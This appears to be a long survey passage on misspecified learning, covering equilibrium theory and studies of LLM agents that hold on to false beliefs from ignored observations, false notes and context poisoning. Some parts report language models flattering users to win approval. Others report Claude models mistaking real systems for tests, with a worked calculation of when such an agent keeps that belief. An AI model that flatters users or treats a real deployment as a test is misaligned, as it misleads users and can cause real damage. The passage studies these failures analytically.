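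The evidence that something has changed arrives at once. At effort 0.5 the agent expects an output of 0.25 and gets 1.25 on average. It concludes that its effort is more productive than it thought, and works harder. The best fit at any fixed effort is θ = (1 + 0.5a)/a, and the best effort for a given θ is a = θ. Both hold when

a² = 1 + 0.5a

which gives a ≈ 1.28 and θ ≈ 1.28. At that effort the agent predicts an output of 1.28 × 1.28 = 1.64, and it gets 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. Its reward after costs is 0.82, while effort 0.5 would give it 1.125.

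The agent does not return to effort 0.5 because it believes that doing so would produce only 0.64 and lower its reward by 0.30. In reality, its reward would rise by 0.30. This state is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It is also self-confirming, because the agent's prediction is exactly right at the only effort level it uses. The agent received the contrary evidence early but used it to revise the wrong part of its beliefs.

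Varying the effort would expose the error, since no single θ fits the output at two effort levels, but it might not correct it. Suppose a developer forces the agent to use effort 0.5 on every other step and lets it choose freely on the rest. The best-fitting θ then rises to about 1.38, further from the true value than before, because the constant makes up most of the output at low effort and the agent attributes all of that output to its effort. The agent now predicts an output of 0.69 at effort 0.5, where the actual output is 1.25, and an output of 1.89 at its chosen effort, where the actual output is 1.69. Anyone who checked the two levels separately would notice the errors, but the agent has no better hypothesis to adopt.

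To correct itself, the agent would need a model with a constant, output = c + θa, and data from more than one level of effort. With data only from effort a = 1.28, it could not distinguish (c = 1, θ = 0.5) from (c = 0, θ = 1.28), because both predict an output of about 1.64.

A worker in another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples makes a similar mistake. Taxes are progressive, but the worker believes that all income is taxed at the same rate, so the worker mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income and works too much. If the worker's model also includes a fixed amount of tax, the worker chooses the right effort, even though the model still wrongly treats the rate on extra income as constant. Because income varies by chance, the worker sees different income levels, which the agent above had to seek out. A false model can therefore be harmless if it is right about the one quantity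 on which the decision depends.

### Which equilibria last, and when behaviour cycles

Learning does not lead to some Berk–Nash equilibria. Suppose the agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads for its fair coin also bets on each flip. Betting on heads is optimal if the probability is 0.75, and 0.75 fits the flips as well as 0.25 does, so always betting on heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Always betting on tails is one too, for the same reason. Yet the agent will do neither, because its belief keeps swinging between the two probabilities and its bets change accordingly.

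Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that an agent can settle on an action only if it is optimal under every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the outcomes it produces. They call this a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the action is also strictly better than all others under each of those hypotheses, the equilibrium is stable, meaning that for any probability below 1, there is a range of starting beliefs from which the agent settles there with at least that probability. The effort equilibrium has this form because only θ = 1.28 fits best at effort 1.28, and 1.28 is then the single best effort. The theorem assumes finite lists of actions and outcomes, so strictly it would cover only a version of the example in which effort and output come in steps.

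Both results hold however much the agent values future reward. A patient agent experiments as long as it expects to learn something useful, but it stops expecting this once its beliefs have concentrated. An agent that thinks its actions have no influence on outcomes has a positive chance of converging to each of these strict equilibria from any initial belief that rules out nothing in the model. The same is true of a sufficiently patient agent that thinks one action's results reveal nothing about the others.

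Randomness in the agent's choices does not guarantee that it will escape a false belief. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its belief and acts as if it were true. When there are two actions and two false hypotheses, and each hypothesis fits better on the data from the action that would be best if it were true, the agent ends up believing one hypothesis and taking the matching action. The sampling determines only how likely each outcome is.

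An agent cycles between two actions if each produces data that favour the other. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, based on work by Nyarko in 1991, a shop can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The shop believes that demand at price x follows a straight line, a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges the shop considers.

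While the shop charges 2, only the line 40 − 3x in its model fits its sales. That line predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the shop raises its price to 10. It then sells 2 units, and several lines in the model fit that result. All of them predict revenue between 53 and 60 at a price of 2, so the shop returns to that price.

In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the shop charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. It believes that demand is 40 − (10/3)x, which implies that both prices would bring in the same revenue. The shop keeps receiving evidence against this belief, because each time it charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 units and sells 2 on average. But it sells slightly more than it expects at the low price, which offsets the shortfall, so its average revenue over time is 66.7, exactly as predicted. A manager who monitored only average revenue would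 see nothing wrong. In this case, the error reduces revenue by about 2% from the best possible level.

The number of actions affects whether such cycles have a stable average. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove that with two actions, and barring exact ties, the share of time an agent spends on each converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also construct a case with more actions in which the shares never settle. Even a long record of such an agent's behavior might not predict how often it will take each action later.

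*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that tell users what they want to hear. In their account, the model has no hypothesis that separates a user's approval from the accuracy of an answer, so when users approve of its agreement, it takes this as a sign that its answers were right. The theory predicts that, depending on the rewards, the model either keeps flattering users or alternates between two kinds of response. Xu and colleagues report that six model families behaved as the theory predicts, and argue that developers should change what a model can believe instead of adjusting rewards.

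The match between theory and behaviour is only indirect evidence for this explanation. The theory describes an agent that fits hypotheses to data and acts optimally on the best one, and it is unclear how closely language models do either. A model that had learned in training to agree with people would also flatter them persistently, even if it had no false belief about accuracy.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

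Errors of equal size can have very different consequences, depending on how the agent's reaction changes what it observes next. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent that holds a fixed false belief about its own ability while trying to learn something else, such as how good its teammates are.

In a simplified version of the model, the agent and its teammates each contribute 5 units of output. The agent decides how much work to delegate, and the right amount equals the teammates' contribution. Output falls by 0.8 units for each unit of delegation above or below that amount. The agent is certain that it contributes 6 units.

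The agent starts with the correct belief about its teammates and delegates 5. It expects an output of 11 and gets 10. Since it cannot lower its estimate of its own ability, it lowers its estimate of the teammates to 4.4 and delegates less. Output then falls to 9.6, which the agent takes as further evidence against them. If we ignore noise and let the agent fit only its latest result, its next estimates are 4.0 and 3.5. Eventually it believes the teammates contribute nothing, delegates nothing, and gets the output of 6 that it expects.

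The agent's freedom to adapt causes the harm. If it had been required to keep delegating 5, its estimate would have stopped at 4.4 and output would have stayed at 10.

An underconfident agent is certain that it contributes only 4. It gets more output than it expects, so it concludes that its teammates are better than they are. It then delegates too much, which lowers output and pushes its estimate of them back towards the truth. The estimate settles at 5.6, with an output of 9.6.

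The agent's belief about its teammates settles when expected and actual output are equal. If each unit of wrong delegation reduces output by k, the final error about teammates, per unit of error in the agent's view of itself, is 1/(1 − k) for an overconfident agent and 1/(1 + k) for an underconfident one. The lost output is k times the error about teammates.

| Cost per unit of wrong delegation | Overconfident by 1: error about teammates | Output lost | Underconfident by 1: error about teammates | Output lost |
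|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The overconfident agent ends up further from the truth, not closer, when each mistake lowers output more, because it has to think even less of its teammates to explain the extra loss. Heidhues and colleagues prove for their general version of this model that the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the original error, while the loss from underconfidence never exceeds it.

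They also show that the false belief passes a natural statistical test. Once the agent has settled, it predicts average output correctly, so the deviations it attributes to chance have the same distribution as the real noise. Even an infinite amount of data from this state would not reveal the error.

An agent that overrates itself and underrates its teammates still acts optimally if the right choice depends only on the team's total ability, because the two errors cancel exactly. The errors harm its decisions when the right action depends much more on the teammates' ability than on its own, or depends on the two in opposite ways, as when deciding how much to delegate.

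### When a false model survives a rival

So far the agent has had no way to replace its model. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), it acts on one model and keeps a second in reserve, updating its beliefs within each. After every outcome it computes the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of everything observed so far under the reserve model, divided by its probability under the current model. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the agent switches models, and it can later switch back by the same rule.

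Ba proves that a false model can survive every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which an agent that used only this model could settle. A model survives if the agent has some chance of keeping it forever. Survival also requires an *entrenched prior*, a starting belief already concentrated near that equilibrium. If the starting belief is more spread out, some rival is certain to displace the model.

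The effort example shows why the starting belief matters. Suppose the rival model is the true one, output = 1 + 0.5a, and the agent switches to it when the Bayes factor in its favor passes 20. An agent that is almost certain that θ is 0.5 uses effort 0.5, predicts 0.25 and gets 1.25 on average. If the noise has a variance of 1, each observation adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so the agent switches after about six steps, when the logarithm passes ln 20 ≈ 3.0. An agent that starts out certain that θ is 1.28 uses effort 1.28, where both models predict 1.64, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 and the agent never switches. The agent is therefore most likely to abandon the false model just after deployment begins, before its adjustment of θ masks the change.

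A false model can look better than a correct one. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version, reports that simple false models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones. Suppose the correct model's prior covers 100 hypotheses and puts 1% on the truth, while the false model's prior puts 95% on θ = 1.28. If those two hypotheses are the only ones in either model that predict 1.64 at effort 1.28, the Bayes factor approaches 95 to 1 in favour of the false model as data from that effort accumulate. The Bayes factor penalises the correct model for its 99 wrong hypotheses, and nothing in the data offsets the penalty.

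The online appendix to Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models* (2025) considers an agent that instead scores each model by its single best-fitting hypothesis. A rival that contains all of the current model's hypotheses and some more always scores at least as high, so an agent that switches to the rival never switches back. If the threshold for switching is low enough, any model can be replaced by some rival, and even the true model can lose to one that fits the noise.

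Overconfidence is also harder to correct than underconfidence when the agent has a competing model to switch to. The appendix shows that if the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, some degrees of underconfidence leave it without any self-confirming equilibrium. Whichever action it takes, the results lead it to prefer another, so its predictions keep failing and a better model can replace the underconfident one.

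All these comparisons are based on how well the models predict. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) instead compares agents by the payoffs they actually receive. The effort agent earns 0.82, while an agent with the true model earns 1.125. A developer could see this difference by comparing the two agents' rewards, but no check of the effort agent's predictions could show it.

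### Evidence explained away

An agent can also keep a false belief even when it considers the truth possible, if it expects the evidence to look much the same whether the belief is true or false. An important example is an agent that believes it is in a test when its actions have real effects, as Claude models did when they mistook real systems for a simulation.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are a test. It then notices ten realistic details, such as plausible customer names or a long history of log files. It judges each to be 0.9 times as likely in a test as in reality, because the people who build tests try to make them realistic. By Bayes' rule, the odds after ten details are

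99 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 34.5

so the agent is still 97% confident that it is in a test. All ten details counted against the belief, and the agent took every one of them into account. If it had judged each detail to be 0.3 times as likely in a test, its confidence would have collapsed to 0.06%.

| How likely each detail is in a test, relative to reality | Confidence in "test" after ten details | Details needed to bring it below 50% |
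|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 44 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.06% | 4 |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the details are independent pieces of evidence, which they may not be. If test builders either copy a whole real system or invent a crude one, an agent that sees one realistic detail should expect the other nine. In the extreme case, all ten count as one, and even a ratio of 0.3 leaves odds of about 30 to 1, which is again 97%. An agent that reasons this way may be right to discount many similar details.

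It is hard to tell from the agent's confidence alone whether it has made a mistake in reasoning. Suppose it treats a realistic detail as 0.9 times as likely in a test as in a real system. If good tests contain nearly all the details that real systems contain, that ratio is correct, and the only error is the starting odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a test, which fitted training but do not fit deployment. Better tests make this error harder to correct, because they bring the ratio closer to 1, so each detail gives the agent less evidence. If the correct ratio is 0.3, the agent is misreading its evidence. An agent that has seen thousands of tests and no real system can estimate how often a detail appears in tests, but has to guess how often it appears in real systems.

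The guess can also be wrong in the other direction. Real systems contain default passwords, placeholder names and half-finished pages. If an agent considers each of these 1.1 times as likely in a test as in a real system, seeing ten of them raises its odds of being in a test from 99:1 to about 257:1. Looking around more then strengthens the false belief, as it did for the delivery robot that misread the new lamp.

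Even an agent that is 97% confident it is in a test need not cause harm. If it weighs the consequences, it should take a risky action only when the damage in a real system would be less than about 34.5 times the benefit in a test. Deleting a customer's database would rarely meet that condition. The danger is greatest when the agent ignores the remaining 3% chance that the system is real.

To settle whether it is in a test, an agent should look for an observation that a test is very unlikely to produce, rather than collect more details of the same kind. One observation that is 100 times as likely in reality as in a test moves the odds about as far as 44 details with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each.

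## False beliefs in language-model agents during long tasks

A language-model agent can fail to use evidence that a belief is wrong, even when that evidence is in its context. The agent's observations during a task stay there until the context fills up or someone clears it.

### Observations that agents read and ignore

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that needs a knife. The environment reports a knife on the table, but in its next line of reasoning the agent writes that it still has to find one, and it looks elsewhere. Neglecting observations in this way was the main failure in unsuccessful attempts at ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household chores.

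The agent's behaviour shows that it ignored the knife, but not when its belief went wrong. To find out, Wang and colleagues stopped the agent at different points and added a yes/no question to its record, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the model's logits for "yes" and "no". A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one word against the other. Because a model may lean towards "yes" on some questions whatever has happened, they subtracted the score that the same question gets without any record:

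β = [ℓ_yes(record, question) − ℓ_no(record, question)] − [ℓ_yes(question alone) − ℓ_no(question alone)]

Finally, they reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so a positive score always means that the belief agrees with the facts.

Because of the subtraction, the score measures how far the record has moved the model towards the truth or away from it. Suppose the true answer is "yes", and the log-odds of "yes" are 1.0 with the record and 2.5 without it. The score is −1.5, which counts as a false belief, although the model would still answer "yes" at odds of 2.7 to 1. As a check, Wang and colleagues compared the probe's answers with what the agents wrote next in 100 sampled cases. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the agent's reasoning implied "no" and in 92% where it implied "yes".

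Wang and colleagues then applied the probe to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. Some of the agents had been trained on expert records and others by reinforcement learning. The probe's score was near zero before the action that produced the observation, and strongly negative after the action but before the observation arrived. The observation raised the score slightly, but it stayed below zero. They call this *belief inertia*.

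The last of these measurements is not very informative. A negative score was almost certain, because the study selected cases in which the agent's next reasoning ignored the observation, and the probe nearly always agrees with the next reasoning. The more interesting finding is that the false belief appeared as soon as the agent had acted, before there was any response to misread. Self-delusion could explain this, since an agent that learned from experts may treat its own action as evidence of what the expert knew, but the study did not test for it. It would also help to know how often agents form an equally wrong expectation and then drop it when the response arrives.

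A long context was not the main cause. When Wang and colleagues cut the record to the last two turns, which included the crucial observation, the agents still ignored that observation in 95% of cases. In another test, the researchers added a description of the environment's true state to the record. The scores turned positive and the agents completed the tasks much more often, so the agents could act on the right belief once they had it. However, a description of the whole state can also contain facts the agent had not yet observed, which would help even an agent without inertia.

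One remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent write down what it expected its last action to do, whether the response matched, and a short summary of the current situation. The summary then replaces the earlier observations. On ALFWorld and two similar benchmarks, EVU raised success rates by an average of 6.8 percentage points on the kinds of tasks seen in training and 9.2 points on unseen ones.

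Most of that gain came from small models trained with the method. Two Qwen models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters gained 10.4 points on average, while DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that only received new instructions, gained 3.3. When DeepSeek already reasoned before every action, EVU raised its success rate on the familiar ALFWorld tasks from 55.7% to 56.4%, which is one more task out of 140. This could mean that stronger models have less to gain, or that the method needs training to work well.

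It is also unclear how much the comparison between expectation and response contributes. The prompt shows the agent the response before asking what it had expected, so the "estimate" is a reconstruction, not a prediction. A shorter record might also help by itself. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simple science experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% on unseen tasks on its own and 70.8% with EVU. MEM1, which only summarises the history, scored 64.9%. If MEM1 ran on the same model, summarising alone would account for about two thirds of the improvement.

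In these cases the agents received the evidence but failed to use it. They were working in the same kind of environment they had trained in, so belief inertia does not require a deployment shift. EVU's larger average gain on unseen tasks may mean that a shift makes the inertia worse, but EVU could help with unfamiliar tasks for other reasons.

### How a confused agent stops asking useful questions

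The household agent wastes a few steps when it ignores an observation. Ignoring one does more harm when the whole task is to gather information, because the agent's next question depends on what it concluded from the last answer. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks, in which a model must discover a hidden number, circuit, story or set of preferences by asking questions.

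They measure how far the agent is from the truth by

Ψ(b) = −ln b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true answer s*. Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 0.69 at a probability of 50%, and 3.0 at 5%. They then compare the agent with an ideal one that receives the same answer and updates by Bayes' rule. Their central assumption is that, beyond some level of confusion, the agent's average update error grows at least in proportion to Ψ, minus a constant. In other words, the more confused an agent already is, the more it gets wrong when it processes the next answer.

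In a simplified example, each answer would lower Ψ by 0.5 on average if the agent used it perfectly, but the agent's mistakes add 0.25Ψ. At a probability of 50%, the mistakes add 0.17, so the agent still makes progress, but at 5% they add 0.75 and leave it further from the truth than before. The two effects balance at Ψ = 2, a probability of 13.5%. Above that probability, the agent tends to find the answer, and below it, asking more questions tends to move the agent further from the truth.

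Zou and colleagues call the bad side of this boundary a *belief trap region*, a set of beliefs that the agent does not leave once it has entered and in which Ψ never falls on average. They prove that such a region exists if their assumption and some milder conditions hold. The proof depends mostly on that assumption, which comes close to stating that confusion leads to more confusion. They tested the assumption on a preference-guessing task with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in both models the errors grew with Ψ.

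The agent also asks worse questions. If it has lost track of which circuits it has excluded, it may test one of them again. The answer is then equally likely under every remaining possibility, so even an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it. The false belief, which began with misread evidence, now also leads the agent to ask questions that cannot correct it.

False beliefs also cause trouble in training, because reinforcement learning assigns credit to the individual steps of an attempt. Suppose an agent's estimated chance of success is 0.4, and a good question raises it to 0.6. The agent then gets confused, asks ten useless questions and fails. If later rewards count fully, the algorithm scores the good question as the final result minus the earlier estimate, 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and makes such questions less likely. If the record stopped just before the useless questions, the score would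 be the new estimate minus the earlier one, 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

Zou and colleagues therefore end training attempts early when the agent appears to be stuck. Their method, T³, uses a different sign for each task:

- In the number game, an attempt ends when a guess contradicts earlier feedback.
- In the circuit game, it ends after three rounds that exclude no candidate.
- In a puzzle about a strange story, it ends after the judge has answered "unknown" five times in a row.
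- In the two tasks about film preferences, it ends when the agent's estimate moves away from the true preferences twice in a row, which the trainer can check only because it knows them.

These signs are imperfect. In number games of this type, a guess that cannot be right sometimes gives more information than a guess that could be, and the rule would count such a guess as confusion.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy nevertheless improved. With PPO, it rose from 61.7% to 77.8% in the circuit game. With GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same problem, it rose from 61.3% to 91.4% in the number game. The largest gain was in film recommendation, from 14.7% to 55.7% with a third algorithm, GSPO. Early stopping also reduced the amount of text in training by up to a third.

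But ending attempts early can help even when the moment is random. When Zou and colleagues stopped attempts in the circuit game with a probability of 10% at each step, accuracy rose to 69.0%, a gain almost half as large as T³'s. Some of the benefit therefore comes from shorter attempts in general. Raising the probability to 50% reduced accuracy to 13.2%, far below the level without early stopping.

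One of the main experiments involved a deployment shift, since the film recommendation task asks the agent to recommend unseen films and so to generalise beyond its training distribution. Zou and colleagues also tested the effect of a shift directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on circuit games with 10 candidates and tested it on larger ones:

| Candidate circuits in the test | Accuracy with PPO | Accuracy with PPO and T³ |
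|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.8% | 86.3% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 35.7% |

T³ helped at every size, but its advantage fell from 18.5 points to 4.2. This decline alone doesn't show that the agents formed more false beliefs, because having more candidates makes the game harder even for a perfect reasoner. Still, the results suggest that a training method can reduce the problem in familiar games while leaving much of it in place in unfamiliar ones.

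The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little from T³, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained clearly. Zou and colleagues suggest that small models fall into the trap so early that the cut leaves little useful training data. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from early 2025, identified 92.7% of the circuits and 95.3% of the numbers without any of this training. On preference guessing, where the agent cannot list the possible answers, it scored 44.7%, compared with 49.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO and T³.

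### Weak questions and weak updating

An agent can fail to learn to ask good questions even when training doesn't penalise them. If it can't use the answers, asking good questions doesn't increase its reward, and if it asks only bad questions, it gets no useful answers to practise with. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this *information self-locking* in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*.

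They observed it in Qwen2.5-7B on a version of preference guessing and on MediQ, a task in which the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. The agent's reward rose during training, but its questions did not become more informative and sometimes got worse.

To separate the agent's ability to ask questions from its ability to update its beliefs, one experiment kept the questions and answers fixed but used a hand-written rule or a more capable model to do the updating. Question quality then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. The agent's own updating had obscured the value of its better questions in the reward used for training.

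Another test replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 10.75 points, from 41.25% to 30.5%, and the trained model's by 5.5 points, from 61% to 55.5%. Training had mainly improved how well the agent used the description it received at the start. A separate measure of how consistently the agent stuck to its first judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

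Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of stubbornness. Part of the drop may occur because an agent that already gets more questions right from the initial description has fewer errors left for the patient to correct. Before training, the patient's answers removed 10.75 of the 69.5 points of error without them, or about 15%. After training, they removed 5.5 of 44.5, or about 12%. By this measure, the agent's use of the answers declined only slightly, but the training was meant to improve it.

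Their theorem explains why progress is slow. Let I be the amount that an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and C the amount of progress towards the truth that the agent's own updates make. If both are small, one training update of size η can increase them by roughly no more than

ηαC for questioning

η(β₁I + β₂C) for updating

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If η is 0.01, α is 1 and C is 0.05, an update can raise I by at most 0.0005. With C at 0.5, the limit would be ten times higher. Each ability limits how fast the other can grow. The agent is not locked in forever, but the theorem gives a minimum number of updates before it can get out.

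The remedy, AREW, gives the training algorithm a rough score for each step. A question gets +1 if it brings out new information and −1 otherwise. An update gets +1 if it raises the agent's confidence in the true answer and −1 if it lowers it. If an attempt contains four good steps and two bad ones, AREW adds λ/4 to the advantage of each good step and subtracts λ/2 from the advantage of each bad step, where λ sets the strength of the correction. These changes add up to zero, so AREW shifts credit between steps in the attempt without changing the final reward.

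Zou and colleagues compared AREW with PPO alone on seven tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested AREW with marks for the questions only and with marks for both questions and updates, and report clear improvements in 27 of the 28 comparisons. With both kinds of marks, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 61.25% on MediQ and from 18.3% to 80.3% on one version of preference guessing.

They also reversed some of the marks at random. In that version of preference guessing, accuracy fell to 40.0% with 10% of the marks reversed, rose to 65.0% with 20%, and was 30.3% with half. Reversing half the marks removes all their information, so the theory predicts no benefit, but accuracy was still well above the 18.3% for PPO alone. This unevenness suggests that scores vary a lot between training runs, so the exact size of any one gain is unreliable, and the consistent direction of the gains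 across tasks is better evidence.

The same habit appeared in a simulated support service for a telephone company. An agent based on Qwen2.5-14B could use the company's tools or guide the customer through a repair. Under PPO, it increasingly left repairs to the customer instead of using the tools, so problems that required the tools remained unsolved. With AREW, the average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under PPO.

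In information self-locking, the agent both fails to use evidence and chooses actions that bring in little of it. The support agent gets little experience with tools it seldom uses, much like the bandit agent that gives up on option B. This can happen without a deployment shift, because the lock forms during training and the agent already asks too few questions when it is deployed. More capable models still have some versions of the problem. Without AREW, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 74.7% on MediQ but only 21.2% on the version of preference guessing where AREW brought Qwen to 80.3%.

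### False statements that the agent keeps rereading

The false beliefs described so far lasted for one attempt at most, but a false belief can last much longer if the agent writes it down and rereads it. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes this in an agent that played Pokémon Blue. The agent kept a list of goals and summaries of its progress in its context. When these included a false statement about the game, it could take a very long time to undo, and the agent could become fixed on impossible or irrelevant goals. The report calls this *context poisoning*.

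One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken goals in Pokémon Blue was to find tea for a guard who blocks the player's way. The guard wants tea in later remakes of the game, but the item does not exist in the original, where he lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. Gemini at times believed that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

This is a spurious belief after a real deployment shift, because the model had learned something true about the remakes and applied it to the original. The belief also determined what the agent observed, since it looked for tea instead of trying the vending machine. Its failed searches were only weak evidence that the tea didn't exist. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an item exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of 40 places. After searching 20 of them without finding it, the agent should still be 90% sure, and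 its confidence should fall below 50% only after 38. If its summary continues to list "find the tea" as a goal, the agent may not lower its confidence even that much.

### Reflections about the wrong task

Some agents write notes to learn from failure. In Reflexion, a widely used method from 2023, the agent attempts a task, writes a short explanation of why it failed, and reads it before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines what happens when the explanation is wrong, using existing records of a Reflexion agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 134 ALFWorld environments.

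Dixit and colleagues looked for notes that had stopped changing. Their Reflection Repetition Rate is the share of an agent's notes after the first that are at least 85% similar in wording to an earlier note. If an agent writes five notes and the last three nearly repeat the second, its rate is 3/4. Of the 50 environments in which the agent wrote any notes, 16 had a rate of at least 0.5. The paper calls these environments "frozen", though the term describes only the agent's notes.

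None of the 121 notes from the frozen environments named the task's object. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, but the agent apparently followed its notes instead. Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*, after the psychological term for false memories that a person sincerely believes.

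Their own figures are a reason for caution about the result of 0 out of 121. They count none of the 16 tasks in the original records as solved, but they list between 2 and 14 attempts at each, and these add up to 121, the number of notes. One would expect this if the agent wrote a note after each failure and stopped when it succeeded. But an agent looking for a tomato is unlikely to complete a task that requires putting a cooled mug in the coffee machine. If the agent did solve these tasks, the analysis may have matched some of the notes with the wrong tasks, and the result would then be weak evidence about the agent's beliefs.

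Dixit and colleagues also reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before every attempt. Without notes, the agent solved two tasks at the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with notes, which suggests that the notes had hindered it on those tasks. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. If the original agent solved those 14 with its notes, it took ten attempts or fewer on 10 of them, so the notes may have done more good than harm overall.

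The repetition rate also correlates strongly with the number of attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Part of this is automatic, because an agent that fails more often writes more notes, and each new note has more earlier ones to resemble. The repetition may also result from the agent not knowing why it keeps failing, which leaves it little new to write.

Dixit and colleagues' fix was a small program that searched the record for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent had repeated. The program put these into the prompt with the task description, so the agent no longer had to work out by itself what had gone wrong before writing its note. The average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and 134 of 156 notes (86%) named the right object, though much of that accuracy may be due to having the task description at the top of the prompt. The agent solved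 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any memory.

In that additional task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but its old notes had led it to follow a search route from a different room. When the program specified which action had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and finished on the fourth attempt. The agent's belief about the room may have been true elsewhere, which would make this a small case of deployment shift. In the other frozen environments, the task stayed the same between attempts, and the agent reread a bad note.

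The type of feedback seems to affect how often an agent's notes freeze. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the agent learns exactly which test its program failed, and its notes froze in only 4 of 23 cases. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that reports only success or failure, they froze in 55 of 67. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. When Dixit and colleagues applied their fix to the four frozen programming problems, the agent solved two, the same number as before, but failed one that it had previously solved.

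GPT-4o mini, a somewhat stronger model, avoided the most obvious error by naming the right object in all 142 of its notes. But it solved only 2 of the 16 tasks, and its notes still had a repetition rate of 0.53. In one environment, it copied its numbered plans into the action field and got "Nothing happens" on nine attempts in a row. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to current agents.

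### A false note on the island

More recent models can also write down false claims that mislead them later. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues had a coding assistant control a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and several high platforms. They named the agent Eko and gave it no task. Thirteen copies based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours there. After each one-hour session, the island was reset and the agent's context was cleared, but its files remained. One file recorded events. Another contained general knowledge about the island, and the agent received this file in full at the start of each session.

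Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents whose files were empty. The experienced agents generally did better. They got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest platform, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. But when asked to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

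Agent 7 was one of the weakest builders. Its notes contained the belief that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead, although other agents stacked blocks by placing them without much difficulty. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this belief, then repeated the task five times with the edited notes and five times with the original ones, using the same model and island. Removing the belief led the agent to build significantly taller towers.

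An agent could easily form such a belief. In one newcomer's session, a block landed beside the tower because the agent gave the wrong height. The agent tried again with a more precise number and built the tower. If an agent instead gives up after a few such failures and writes that placing does not work, it will throw its blocks from then on and get no more evidence about placing. The note then persists for the same reason as the pessimist's low estimate of option B, and it also survives the clearing of the agent's context. Cloos and colleagues found that the agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

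The belief was false from the start. The agent formed and used it on the same island, so there was no deployment shift. Only the goal changed, from choosing its own activities to building a tower. The error may have had little effect before, but it mattered for the new goal.

An improvement after a deletion does not prove that the deleted note was false, because a true note can also steer an agent away from a better method. Agent 1 had correctly noted that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Without this note, it needed 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest platform. But it got more objects onto the platform in the task that counted them, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

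These tests cover three selected agents, and all five repetitions of each test used the same notes. They show that a false note can do harm, but not how often agents write one. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents each on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, but did not delete notes from those agents' files. Both models did a much narrower range of activities than Opus 4.7, which would give them fewer chances to write false notes and to find out that a note is wrong.

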